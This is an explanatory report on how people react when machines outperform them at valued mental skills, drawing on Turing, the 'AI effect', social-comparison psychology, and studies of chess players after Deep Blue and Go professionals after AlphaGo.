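# How people react when machines outperform them at valued mental skills, and what it means for AI oversight

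## The kinds of reaction and how to tell them apart

By one measure or another, machines now outperform skilled people at several mental skills that people admire or earn a living from, including chess, Go, illustration, prose and mathematics. People react to this in different ways. Those who have lost to a machine also vote, advise governments and give evidence about AI, so their reactions may influence the debate over AI oversight, meaning the rules, outside testing and human supervision that keep AI companies and their systems accountable.

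In a hypothetical case, a magazine prints two translations of the same short story, one by a literary translator and one by a machine, without saying which is which. Most readers prefer the machine's. This is a blind comparison, a test in which the judges do not know whether a person or a machine made each work. It is also an example of outperformance, which means that a machine does better than a skilled person by a stated measure. The measure here is readers' preference, so the result does not show which version is more faithful to the original. The translator can react in at least five ways.

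- Denial: she rejects the evidence or explains it away. The readers were careless, or the story was an easy one.
- Redefinition: she changes what the skill consists of, now that the machine has met the earlier standard. Translation, she decides, was always about having lived in two languages. (Some people redefine being human in the same way.)
- Withdrawal: she gives up translating, or stops entering competitions that admit machines.
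- Adoption: she takes up the machine as a teacher, tool or partner, perhaps for first drafts.
- Collective resistance: she joins other translators in a strike, a pledge or a campaign for a ban.

One person may show several of these reactions, even in the same week. She might sign the pledge on Monday and let the machine draft a dishwasher manual on Tuesday. The names describe what people do, whether or not they are right to do it. The magazine's readers, for example, may really have been careless.

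### A task stops counting once a machine does it

Of the five reactions, people in computing noticed redefinition first and complained about it most. They call it the "AI effect", in which people see a task as a sign of intelligence until a machine can do it, and then see it as mere computation.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, expected resistance before any machine could play chess well. In a 1947 lecture on a computer then being designed, he divided its future staff into "masters", who would write its programs, and "servants", who would feed it cards. He thought machines would eventually take over both jobs, but the masters might resist by surrounding their work with mystery and making excuses in "well chosen gibberish". A year later he listed reasons why people assume that machines cannot be intelligent. The first was an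 unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power, which he found as much among intellectual people as among others, since "they have more to lose".

Turing (1950) called this attitude the "Heads in the Sand" objection. It holds that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, so we should hope and believe that they cannot exist. Turing granted that people seldom put it so openly, but he thought it affected most of those who considered the matter at all. He expected it to be strong among intellectuals, because they value thinking highly and base their belief in human superiority on it. He offered them consolation and did not try to refute the objection.

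In the same paper he also discussed objections from people who concede everything machines have done so far but say that no machine will ever do X. His examples of X include being kind, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. He attributed this belief less to pride than to experience, since people had generalised from the thousands of machines they had seen, nearly all of them clumsy and good for one narrow job. So "a machine will never do that" can come from wounded vanity or from experience of bad machines, and you can't tell which from the sentence alone.

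Turing gave a further explanation in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, a BBC radio discussion (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952). He sketched how a computer might reason by analogy, and predicted that his listeners would accept all of it and still say "I wouldn't call it thinking". He said that once people can see cause and effect at work in a process, they regard it as "unimaginative donkey-work", and that one might be tempted to define thinking as the mental processes nobody yet understands. Max Newman, a mathematician on the same programme, replied that the mosaics in the churches of Ravenna are still pictures, even though binoculars show them to be little coloured stones with cement in between.

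Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* treats AI as the latest in a long Western tradition of attempts to make artificial minds. She observed that once a program solved a problem, people stopped taking the problem as evidence of intelligence. In a piece for Edge, McCorduck attributed the intensity of the old argument over whether machines could think to a generation of Western intellectuals "who took their identity mainly from their intelligence". She thought the disputed definition of thinking was social, not scientific, and that by the end of the 1980s most people had stopped asking the question because the answer had become "Of course".

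The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler, but it is usually misquoted. In *CV*, a list of adages on his website, Tesler gives the common wording as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet" and says that he actually said, around 1970, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The misquotation reads as a researcher's complaint that his field never gets credit, but the original is about people in general. Tesler explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so for them whatever a machine can do must be something else. He added that they treat animals the same way, even though animals don't threaten anyone's job.

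The evidence for all this is weak. Turing was making a prediction, and McCorduck and Tesler were reporting what they had noticed from inside or near a field whose members wanted recognition. The magazine American Heritage was giving an impression when it wrote in 2001 that most people had come to see the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory as mere calculation. None of them followed the same individuals before and after a machine's success, so the people who once called chess a test of intellect may not be the ones who later called it arithmetic, in which case nobody changed their definition of intellect.

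People may also have a good reason to change their view of a skill after a machine masters it. Among humans, a gift for one hard mental task seems a fair sign of ability at others, so it was reasonable to treat chess as a sign of general intelligence. Then a machine that could do nothing else played superbly, which showed that chess skill doesn't require general intelligence. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin have since run experiments on whether news of AI's advances changes what people call essential to being human, providing a kind of evidence that the anecdotes lack.

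### What people stand to lose

Psychologists have described more exactly the losses Turing had in mind, mostly in work on how people compare themselves with other people, not with machines. Abraham Tesser, an American social psychologist, studied social comparison, the habit of judging oneself by how others do. He found that being beaten hurts most when the skill is central to a person's self-image and the winner is someone close. For example, a keen cook can take pride in a sister's win at a piano competition, but a pianist would find the same win harder to accept.

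In an experiment that Tesser published with Jonathan Smith in 1980, men gave clues in a word-guessing game to friends and to strangers. They gave their friends easier clues when the experimenters described it as just a game, but gave the strangers easier clues when it was described as a measure of important abilities. Tesser also wrote that losers can ease the hurt by thinking less of the winner's performance, caring less about the skill, or keeping away from the winner. Denial and withdrawal resemble these responses. It is less clear that losing to a machine hurts in the same way, because in Tesser's account defeat hurts more when the winner is someone close, and a computer program is not a friend or relative.

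Social comparison explains the translator's bad week, but not why someone who speaks only one language might also feel uneasy on reading about her. Psychologists explain this with social identity, an idea that Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s. People draw part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to, and they care how those groups compare with others. Football supporters, for example, say "we lost" about matches they didn't play in. When a machine beats a human champion, people may likewise feel the loss as translators, as members of a nation, or as human beings.

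A group can feel diminished without getting any worse at what it does. Suppose a village is known for its cheese, and a factory elsewhere learns to make it perfectly. The village's cheese tastes the same as before, but the villagers are no longer the only people who make it. Psychologists use the term "distinctiveness threat" for a group's discomfort at seeing itself lose what set it apart. Tesler's remark about animals fits this well, as does Turing's 1948 comment that being superseded by another animal species would be almost as disagreeable as being superseded by machines.

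Language is perhaps the hardest loss of this sort. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) links humanity's achievements to the communities of knowledge that language, especially writing, made possible. Because chatbots now seem to use language as well as people do, the paper asks whether humans are uniquely intelligent at all.

Another distinction comes from research on prejudice, in which Walter and Cookie Stephan sorted people's fears about immigrants and other outsiders into realistic and symbolic threats. A realistic threat is a perceived danger to jobs, safety or resources, while a symbolic threat is a perceived danger to identity, values or status. The translator faces a realistic threat if her fees fall by half, and a symbolic one if her fees stay the same but her nephew asks why anyone would still learn Portuguese. "Realistic" refers to what is in danger and does not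 mean that the fear is well founded.

Turing described both around 1951. He foresaw great opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, but thought they were probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do keeping up with the machines. In the same paper he described a much larger realistic threat, writing that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. He also told BBC listeners that even if people kept the machines subservient, by turning off the power at the right moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". The two kinds of threat call for different remedies, because compensation can make up for lost fees but does little for a person who feels humbled.

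### Three questions to ask of an objection

Turing noticed that speakers on this subject usually offered "a grain of comfort", a statement that some particularly human characteristic lay beyond any machine. Some of these statements only offer comfort, but others are correct. Three questions help to tell them apart, though none is enough on its own.

**Was the standard stated before the machine met it?** In 1947 Turing said that it would probably be quite easy to program a computer to beat an average chess player, and that he would not consider the victory very significant. He wanted a machine that could learn from experience. Someone who held that view in 1947 could dismiss a chess program's win fifty years later without redefining anything. A 
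person who dismissed the win after calling chess the summit of the intellect until the day of the defeat would have more to explain, because their standard changed only after the machine met it.

A standard proposed after a machine has met the old one can still be a good standard. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and many of its early users reportedly believed that it understood them. Anyone who had thought that holding a conversation required understanding now had a good reason to ask for a harder test. People who propose a new standard at that point should explain what the old test missed.

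**Is the standard applied to people too?** Turing asked for "fair play" for machines. He said that a mathematician who blunders while trying out a new method gets another chance, whereas the machine "would probably be allowed no mercy". He also noted that examiners already use conversation to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it parrot-fashion, so a machine that passed the same examination would have some claim to the same verdict. McCorduck pointed out that most people, like machines, do not think like Einstein.

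Judges who are determined not to be fooled can set a standard so strict that some humans fail it. Turing's editor, Jack Copeland, reports on a contest at Dartmouth College in January 2000 in which judges interviewed hidden respondents one at a time. The judges mistook humans for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a human. Copeland suspects this happened because they were determined not to be taken in.

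Sometimes, though, it is right to hold people and programs to different standards. A translator who gets a dosage wrong in a medicine leaflet makes one error, and her client can ask her about it, while a program may make the same error in every leaflet it handles. It is reasonable to require more checks of the program, as long as whoever requires them can point to a difference like this.

**Does the standard move again when the machine meets it?** One revision may be a correction, but Tesler was describing a run of them, each made just after a machine succeeded. Honest people also sometimes move a standard more than once, because they couldn't say at the outset what they wanted. In a 1952 discussion with Newman and others, for example, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson wanted to see a machine reject a program because it disliked the program. Newman replied that he could easily write a routine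 to print a statement of dislike, and that Jefferson would rightly call this a childish trick, but that it was "hard to pin down what you want".

Some critics hold the same position whatever machines achieve. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* maintains that computers cannot think and that they are valuable for exactly this reason, since they let people think and preserve the thoughts in executable form. No match result could count against that position, so it has to rest on philosophical argument, and it doesn't help us decide whether a machine has outperformed anyone. Other critics object only to the name. Emily Bender (2026) argues that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from its first use, in a 1950s grant proposal whose writers needed a label that would cover diverse problems and appeal to their funder. A person can agree with all of this and still fully accept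 the machine's results, so it would be a mistake to class this objection as denial.

### Motives and truth

A view is not false just because someone has a motive for holding it. The Heads in the Sand objection is a bad argument because it concludes that machines cannot think from the premise that it would be dreadful if they did. It would be just as bad coming from someone with nothing at stake. The premise may still be true, and Turing, who mocked the inference, himself expected machines to humble people.

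The same goes for people with more ordinary things to lose. An illustrator who is losing commissions has a strong motive to believe that an AI company copied her pictures without permission, and the company has a strong motive to believe that it did nothing wrong. Both motives are grounds for checking the evidence carefully, but who is right depends on whether the company copied the pictures and whether it had permission.

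## Chess players after Deep Blue

Computers have played better chess than any human since the mid-2000s, so chess offers more years of evidence than most skills about how people react when machines outperform them. Players have accused computers of cheating, teamed up with them and learned from them. They have also kept computers out of their own tournaments and continued to play.

### Predictions about chess and thought

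At a party in 1968, David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, won a friendly game against John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher. McCarthy told him that a program would beat him within ten years, and Levy bet £500 that none would. He recalls in *The History of Computer Chess* that he was earning £895 a year at the time. He won the bet in 1978 by beating the program CHESS 4.7 in Toronto. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* gives his reason for playing as "to defend the human race against the coming invasion". Despite the grand language, he had made a precise prediction with a deadline, and his doubt wasn't denial because programs couldn't yet beat him.

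In 1984, experts on a panel still could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Five years later, machines from Carnegie Mellon University beat two respected grandmasters, holders of the game's highest title.

Douglas Hofstadter, a computer scientist, made a bolder prediction than Levy's in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He thought no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He expected a program that could do so to have general intelligence and a temperament, and thought it might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Davis considered the prediction "thoroughly disproved" by IBM's Deep Blue, which chose superb moves but could not answer simple questions about chess, such as whether a bishop on a black square could ever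 reach a white one.

In February 1996 Deep Blue won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match 4–2. In a New York Times article about the match, which also ran in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, Hofstadter said he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. A chess player could bypass deep thinking "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". He had ranked chess with composing music and writing literature in 1979, but now ranked it below them because it lacked their emotional depth. He said he would find it terrible if a computer produced music or literature of artistic quality.

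Hofstadter put both views on record, admitted that he had changed his mind and gave a sensible reason. Herbert Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, drew a different conclusion from the same evidence. He said in the same article that Deep Blue was thinking, because it could recognise useless moves and discard them. No chess result could settle the disagreement, because Hofstadter had kept his idea of thought and decided that chess didn't need it, while Simon still saw chess as an example of thought and accepted that a machine could think.

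### The 1997 match

Kasparov played a six-game match against an improved Deep Blue in New York in May 1997. He won the first game. In the second, Deep Blue, playing white, slowly restricted his pieces until he resigned. Chabris writes in *Brave New Chess World* that the game shocked even the machine's developers. Analysts soon found that Kasparov could probably have forced a draw when he resigned. The next three games were draws. In the sixth, he allowed a knight sacrifice that opening experts already knew to be dangerous, and he resigned after 19 moves. Deep Blue won the match 3.5–2.5, with each draw counting as half a point. It was the first match Kasparov had ever lost.

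The second game made Kasparov suspicious. Deep Blue had passed up a chance to win pawns and instead made a quiet move that shut down his counterplay. Computers of that time usually took material when they could, so he suspected a strong human player had stepped in. He compared the move to the goal Diego Maradona scored with his hand at the 1986 World Cup, and he demanded the logs of the machine's calculations. IBM refused during the match but later published them online. It also turned down a rematch and retired the machine.

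A year earlier, Kasparov had drawn the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. In the first game of the 1996 match, Deep Blue gave up a pawn for a long-term advantage. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov called this "a wonderful and extremely human move" and his first glimpse of artificial intelligence. In 1997, he took a human-looking move as a sign that a human had made it. He may have reacted differently because he had won the first match and was struggling in the second.

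*When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025), a sociological study of professional chess, argues that Kasparov's suspicion of human help was plausible at the time. Chess programs then combined fast calculation with whatever knowledge grandmasters could spell out as rules, so a grandmaster's intuition could still have improved their play. Kasparov had also asked for the right evidence, because the machine's logs could show whether it had found the move by itself. He never proved the accusation. Twenty years later, in his 2017 book *Deep Thinking*, he concluded that Deep Blue had not cheated, though he still objected to IBM's conduct.

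Other people accepted that the machine had won fairly but belittled the win. A columnist for the Denver newspaper Westword described Deep Blue as "a glorified washer-dryer with the Caro-Kann Defense stuffed inside it". McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, noted that many people were rushing to assure the public that the computer was not intelligent. McDermott, who taught AI, admitted he had been wrong to tell his students a year earlier that computers would need many years to challenge the best humans.

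### Teams of people and machines

Kasparov soon tried working with computers. In June 1998, in León, Spain, he played a match against another leading grandmaster, Veselin Topalov, in which both men could consult a computer during the games. The match ended 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier. Kasparov called the format "advanced chess", and others called the human-computer teams "centaurs". In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an open tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Many people took such results to mean that a person and a machine together would always beat a machine alone.

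Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, tested how much a person's chess skill mattered when they played with a program's help. They compared the results of 112 players in ordinary chess, in centaur chess, where a person and a program play as a team, and in engine chess, where chess programs (engines) play each other and people only select and adjust them. They measured skill by Elo rating, which is calculated from past results. The players averaged just over 1,800, which is good amateur strength, while the world's best have ratings above 2,800.

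In ordinary games, a player with 183 more rating points was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur and engine games, this advantage almost disappeared. Draws made up 39% of ordinary games, 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games. Some people got better results with machines than others, but this ability was unrelated, or even negatively related, to their own chess skill. The comparison is fairly clean because the same people played in different formats. However, the analysis of engine chess used only 122 games, and most of the players were amateurs, so we can't tell how much a world champion would have added.

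People were useful in these teams only while they had chess knowledge that the machine lacked. In 2017 Google's DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human advice about what makes a position good. Engines that learned this way soon surpassed people even at long-term planning, which had been the human contribution, and the centaurs' advantage ended after about twenty years. Anicker quotes a former challenger for the world title who said in 2024 that he was no longer sure he would add anything to a supercomputer.

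### What players learned from engines

People trained with chess computers long before Deep Blue. The machines went on sale in Western Europe in 1977, but Soviet players had practically no access to them until about 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) uses this gap as a natural experiment, comparing players in the two regions before, during and after the years when only one had the machines. The data cover more than 20,000 players and half a million tournament games, according to the researchers' summary in INSEAD Knowledge, *How AI Can Improve Human Performance*.

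In a working-paper version of the study, Gaessler and Piezunka estimated that access to chess computers added about 11 Elo points to a player's rating, making the player about 3% more likely to beat a former equal. Western players pulled ahead after 1977, and the difference faded after 1989. The benefit went mainly to players weaker than the best machine on sale. Players with access to a machine stronger than they were also entered fewer tournaments, perhaps because they no longer needed them for practice.

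Chess computers were less useful for teaching people to exploit mistakes. Human opponents blunder when they are tired or distracted, but computers don't, so a person who trains with a computer sees fewer blunders. Gaessler and Piezunka tested this using 93,306 observations from games between Western and Soviet players. They counted a move as a blunder if a modern engine rated it among roughly the worst tenth. An opponent's blunder raised the chance of winning by about 32 percentage points for players without access to chess computers and by about 30 points for those with access.

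This difference is statistically significant but small, and the players with access still won more often overall. The researchers also knew where players lived but not whether they used a chess computer. Many of the players without access were Soviet, and they may instead have been better at punishing blunders because they had better coaches.

Early chess computers were too weak to help the best players. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, studied what happened to elite players as engines caught up with and then overtook them. For each year from 1985 to 2021, they selected the world's top 20 players, the top 20 under 20 and the top 20 over 65. They used Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, to assess moves 11 to 60 in these players' tournament games. Including the opponents' moves, this came to more than 11.6 million decisions. Their main measure, accuracy,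 is higher when a player's moves are closer in quality to the engine's choices.

The top players' accuracy rose gradually, roughly in line with the strength of the best engine available to them (a correlation of 0.75). Bilalić and colleagues found no sudden jump in it, either when strong programs and the internet reached home computers in the late 1990s or when AlphaZero's methods spread twenty years later. The only jump in the late 1990s was among juniors, around 1999. The over-65s improved suddenly in the mid-2010s, but this may only reflect better data.

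Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero was his hero and that it had made him a very different player. But his accuracy in 2018 and 2019 was slightly below its peak in the early 2010s.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from engines. Any two things that rise over the same 37 years will be correlated, and Bilalić and colleagues call their evidence about the 1990s largely circumstantial. Accuracy is also measured by agreement with an engine, so players can raise it by memorising engine moves, as they now do. The study leaves out the first ten moves of each game because they are usually well-known theory, but players often prepare further than that. Anicker mentions a French grandmaster whose opponent surprised him with a computer-prepared sacrifice 18 moves into the game. He also quotes a commentator who called the gap between players' computer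 preparation and their own understanding "terrible".

Young players may have gained the most. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster in 1958 at 15 years and 6 months, and nobody beat his record until 1991. By 2002 the record was 12 years and 7 months. But some coaches limit the use of computers. Fraser describes in *The Grandmasters Who Never Read a Chess Book* how the coach of the young grandmaster Javokhir Sindarov runs training blocks of ten to fourteen days, with eight hours a day at the board and no computer.

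### Cheating and opening preparation

Once a phone could play better than the world champion, a player could cheat by looking at one for a few seconds. In 2019 the international chess federation, FIDE, took away Igors Rausis's grandmaster title and banned him for six years after he used a phone in the toilet during a tournament.

In 2022 Carlsen withdrew from a tournament in St Louis after losing to Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American, and later said he believed that Niemann had cheated more than Niemann had admitted. Niemann admitted cheating in some online games when he was younger but denied ever cheating at the board. FIDE found no evidence that he had, and fined Carlsen for withdrawing without a valid reason. Carlsen suspected that a machine was secretly helping his opponent, the reverse of Kasparov's suspicion in 1997 that a human was helping Deep Blue. Organisers now search players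 for electronic devices and often delay the broadcast of their moves.

Engines have also changed the opening phase. Professionals all have access to the same engines, and they memorise long sequences of strong moves. Some deliberately play slightly worse moves to reach a position their opponent hasn't studied. Anicker thinks this may explain why elite accuracy fell in 2020 and 2021, whereas Bilalić and colleagues suggest the cause was faster games and the switch to playing from home during the pandemic.

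A more radical remedy is Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns into one of 960 starting positions, too many for anyone to prepare for. Fischer introduced it in 1996, before Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, so it began as a protest against memorised openings in general. Players now have a stronger reason to try it because of engines.

### Does chess show that machines do no harm?

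People still play chess. Chess.com, the largest online chess site, announced its 100 millionth member in December 2022. Members are registered accounts, not necessarily regular players, and much of the growth in membership followed the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*. Anicker reports that tournaments, prize funds and streaming audiences have all grown, but he gives no figures.

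He also analysed about 271 hours of commentary on major tournaments from 2013 to 2024, and describes how engines made chess easier to watch. In 2013 the commentators worked without engines because they wanted to give a human view, but viewers with an engine at home often knew better than they did who was winning. From 2014 broadcasts began to show the engine's evaluation as a bar, so even a beginner could see when a player had made a serious mistake. Commentators still praise moves that the engine dislikes, but call them good "practically speaking". Players and commentators used to argue over the best move. Now they leave that to the engine and concentrate on the contest between two people, which redefines what chess is about.

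Chess survived, but its players now live with suspicion of cheating, spend much of their time memorising, and have lost their authority over what counts as good chess. Several features of chess also protected it, and other skills may not share them.

Most people who play chess have never earned anything from it, so they had no income to lose to Deep Blue. Nor was Deep Blue a cheaper replacement for grandmasters. Kasparov even made money from playing it. Maclean's (1996) reported that he received $550,000 of the $690,000 in prize money for the 1996 match. The threat to chess players was therefore mostly symbolic. An illustrator whose clients switch to a machine loses income, and we can infer little from the survival of chess about whether she will find other work.

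People watch chess because they care about the players and want to see how they cope under pressure, and a machine that plays better doesn't replace that. Anicker contrasts this with radiology, where an accurate diagnosis matters more than who made it. He thinks people are safer in activities that others value for the human taking part, such as sport, than in those valued mainly for their results.

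Chess also has an unusually clear measure of skill. Anyone who doubts that an engine is stronger can play against it, so denial is hard to keep up. In fields such as journalism, where people disagree about what good work is, he expects practitioners to resist for longer and to redefine the work around what humans contribute.

Perhaps the most important protection is that chess players can compete separately from machines. Tournament organisers can ban engines and search players for phones, but an illustrator can't stop her clients from using an image generator. Some chess competitions lack this separation. In the centaur tournaments that Krakowski and colleagues studied, being good at chess gave players almost no advantage. The federation that runs international correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, allows engines, and most top-level games now end in draws.

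## Go professionals after AlphaGo

Go players had much less warning than chess players, who watched programs improve for decades before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. In January 2016, Go players learned that a program had beaten a professional in an even match. By the middle of March, a stronger version had beaten Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players in the world.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more territory wins. The game began in China about 3,000 years ago. It supports a large profession in China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, each of which has more than ten major company-sponsored tournaments a year, according to *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how professionals learned from machines.

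In 2015, Go players had good reasons to think professionals would stay ahead of computers. The first two moves can be played in 400 ways in chess and about 130,000 ways in Go. No computer could work through all the possibilities, and Fortune (2016) explained that players have to "sense the best moves". The older Go programs also still played like amateurs, with Elo ratings below 2,000, while the best humans were rated around 3,800.

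To build AlphaGo, Google's DeepMind trained one neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) on human games to predict likely moves, and another to estimate which side was winning. AlphaGo then improved by playing vast numbers of games against itself.

### Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

In October 2015 AlphaGo won a private match 5–0 against Fan Hui, a Chinese-born professional who lived in France and had been European champion three times. *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, a history by the Go-teaching site Go Magic, describes how other players explained the result. Some questioned Fan's strength or suggested that years of playing in Europe had dulled his game. Others sympathised with him over the strain of losing repeatedly to a machine. AlphaGo's play also looked familiar and rather cautious, and it made mistakes.

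Most of this was fair. Fan was not among the elite of East Asian Go, and analysis with later programs has confirmed that AlphaGo made mistakes in those games. Lee studied the games before his own match and concluded that the only question was whether he would win 5–0 or 4–1. His prediction was badly wrong, but he wasn't in denial, because he had based it on the best evidence he had. The games were five months old by then, and AlphaGo had kept training against itself since.

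The match took place in Seoul in March 2016. In the first game, AlphaGo started a complicated fight early, the kind of position Lee was famous for winning, and he lost. In the second, it played move 37, a stone on the fifth line from the edge that commentators almost unanimously said no human would play. The move seemed to give Lee territory but turned out to support several weak groups of stones at once. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recounts that DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human choosing it at 1 in 10,000.

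Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. He said afterwards that he had thought AlphaGo only calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Lee credited the machine, whereas Kasparov had suspected that a human was behind a surprising move in 1997. One of AlphaGo's own engineers, however, played the program down, calling it "really a very, very simple program" in a documentary about the match. Turing had predicted that people who can see how a machine works would react this way.

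After losing the third game, and with it the match, Lee won the fourth. AlphaGo responded badly to his 78th move and never recovered. The crowd applauded him as none had for his world titles, and Fortune's *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016) carried the news around the world. He lost the fifth game, and the match ended 4–1. Lee had more reason than anyone to celebrate the one human win, but in 2019 he attributed it to a bug in the program's response to a tricky move. Stronger programs have since shown that the move shouldn't have worked, and that AlphaGo was still comfortably ahead after it.

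Some people still hoped that a stronger player would do better. Fortune (2017) reported that, around the start of 2017, an updated AlphaGo won all 60 unofficial online games it played against leading professionals, including China's Ke Jie, the world number one. Ke then played an official match against AlphaGo in May 2017. The American Go teacher Nate Morse, whom Lantz interviewed in *Go Lives*, recalls that people still gave Ke a chance. Ke lost 3–0, and Morse now thinks Ke could not have won a single game.

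### What professionals learned from the programs

DeepMind published an article about how AlphaGo worked but did not release the program. Professionals could not use a program like it until February 2017, when a free program called Leela adopted a similar method. Before that, they studied books and old games and reviewed their own games with other players.

Choi and colleagues used Leela's release to measure what professionals learned. They took 24,973 major games played by 1,241 professionals from 2015 to 2019 and used a later program, Leela Zero, to assess the first 30 moves of each, or 749,190 moves in total. For each move, they calculated how much lower the player's chance of winning was than it would have been with the program's best move. Tournament rules forbid players from consulting a program during a game, so any improvement had to come from what they had learned beforehand.

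Before the release, the average move reduced a player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points. Afterwards, the average loss was about 0.76 points smaller, a reduction of roughly 30%. These losses add up, since a player makes 15 of these moves in the opening alone. Players had been improving slightly before 2017, but they improved about seventeen times as fast afterwards. They also chose the program's top move more often. Serious errors, which cut the chance of winning by ten points or more, fell by about a third.

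Everyone gained access to the programs at nearly the same time, so the researchers had no group of professionals without access to compare against. They also didn't know who used the programs, so they relied on age and country as proxies for use. Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players, although the two groups had followed similar trends until the release. Chinese and South Korean players improved more than Japanese players, who had been less exposed to the new programs. AlphaGo never played a match in Japan, and Google searches for it there were a small fraction of those in the other two countries. An expert told the researchers that the Japanese regard Go as an art form, which may also have slowed their improvement.

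These comparisons make it hard to argue that professionals just happened to get better in 2017. An earlier program, Crazy Stone, had no visible effect when it came out in 2015. In chess, Gaessler and Piezunka found that even machines weaker than the best humans helped some players improve, but Go professionals seem to have needed a machine better than they were.

It is less clear how much better they became because, as with accuracy scores in chess, players can do well on this measure by memorising a program's moves. Game results provide a partial check. Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones before the release and 58.5% afterwards. Adjusting for other differences between players reduced this gain from 5.4 to 2.4 percentage points. The advantage in move quality that younger players gained was also largest in the opening, where memory helps most, and shrank to a quarter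 of that size when the researchers measured it over the first 180 moves.

Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* describes a study in which Minkyu Shin of City University of Hong Kong and colleagues (2023) assessed 5.8 million moves from games played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used the program KataGo to simulate 10,000 ways the game might continue, and compared the human's choice with KataGo's. The quality of human decisions stayed roughly level for 66 years and began to climb after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017.

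They also recorded how early in each game the sequence of moves first differed from every earlier recorded game. A game that first differed at move 9 counted as more novel than one that first differed at move 15. After AlphaGo, players made novel moves earlier. Those moves also improved, from worse on average than familiar moves before 2016 to better afterwards.

This is the best evidence against the idea that machines made Go players less inventive, though it doesn't settle the matter. A move counts as novel if no human had played it in a recorded game, even if the player first saw it in KataGo's analysis. The researchers tested for memorisation and concluded that it did not fully account for the better decisions and was unlikely to account for the novelty. But a player can also borrow an idea from a machine and use it in a position the machine never showed him, and it would then be hard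 to say whether the player or the machine invented the move.

The two sides also disagree about who gained most. Choi and colleagues found that performances improved at every level, by up to 49.3% in the weakest fifth and up to 44.8% in the top tenth, so the gap narrowed slightly. In a July 2026 lecture reported in the Seoul Shinmun's *Lee Sedol on the Tenth Anniversary of the AlphaGo Match* (2026), Lee said that top players make better use of AI and have pulled further ahead. Both could be right, because the study covers openings up to 2019, and openings are the easiest part to copy, while Lee was talking about the whole game over the whole decade. Shin Jin-seo has come to dominate Go in that time.

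### Copying the blue spot

Shin Jin-seo, a South Korean born in 2000, is the world's top-ranked Go player, nicknamed "Shintelligence" because his moves closely resemble a machine's. When he prepares for a match, he spends most of his waking hours with the Go program KataGo, which marks the move it rates best with a blue spot, and he tries to work out why that move is best. He told MIT Technology Review that this is "almost like an ascetic practice" and that he has to follow the program's directions to some extent (article reposted by Fanatical Futurist as *AI and intelligence*, 2026).

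The article cites a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League (baduk is the Korean name for Go) in which Shin's moves matched the AI's 37.5% of the time, against an average of 28.5% for all players. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* takes such evidence to mean that professionals now replicate the machine's moves instead of developing a style of their own. The figures don't support so strong a conclusion. Nearly two-thirds of Shin's moves differ from the machine's first choice, and a very strong player would often agree with a very strong program even if he had never seen it. Choi and colleagues provide better evidence of copying. They found that players chose the program's moves more often soon after its release, and that among young players the increase was largest for the program's first choice.

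Lee regrets the change. In remarks to MIT Technology Review that also appear in Matovic's forum thread about the article, he said he had learned Go as an art and compared studying it today to copying from an answer key. Morse thinks the same period loosened old habits. For generations, players learned *joseki*, standard sequences of moves for a corner of the board, and played them through to the end. According to Morse, players then learned that they can break off almost any sequence at almost any point if something elsewhere on the board matters more, though people had expected only to replace the old sequences with the machine's. A professional who took that lesson, rather than just memorising the new sequences, has more choices than before.

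Shin appears to want to do the first. He told the Seoul Shinmun (*The Future of AI and Humans Depends on Coexistence*, 2026) that memorising blue spots is not enough and that players have to work things out in their own way.

Players have also lost some of their authority as teachers of one another. Opponents and their friends traditionally replayed a game afterward and argued over where the loser had gone wrong. Shin said in 2021 that the programs had made this "almost meaningless", since a player can see at once that a move cut the chance of winning from 60% to 40%. In the same interview, he also said that the programs had given him limitless help. Chess commentators gave up the same kind of argument, but Go professionals had used the replay to learn as well as to socialize, so it lost one of its purposes.

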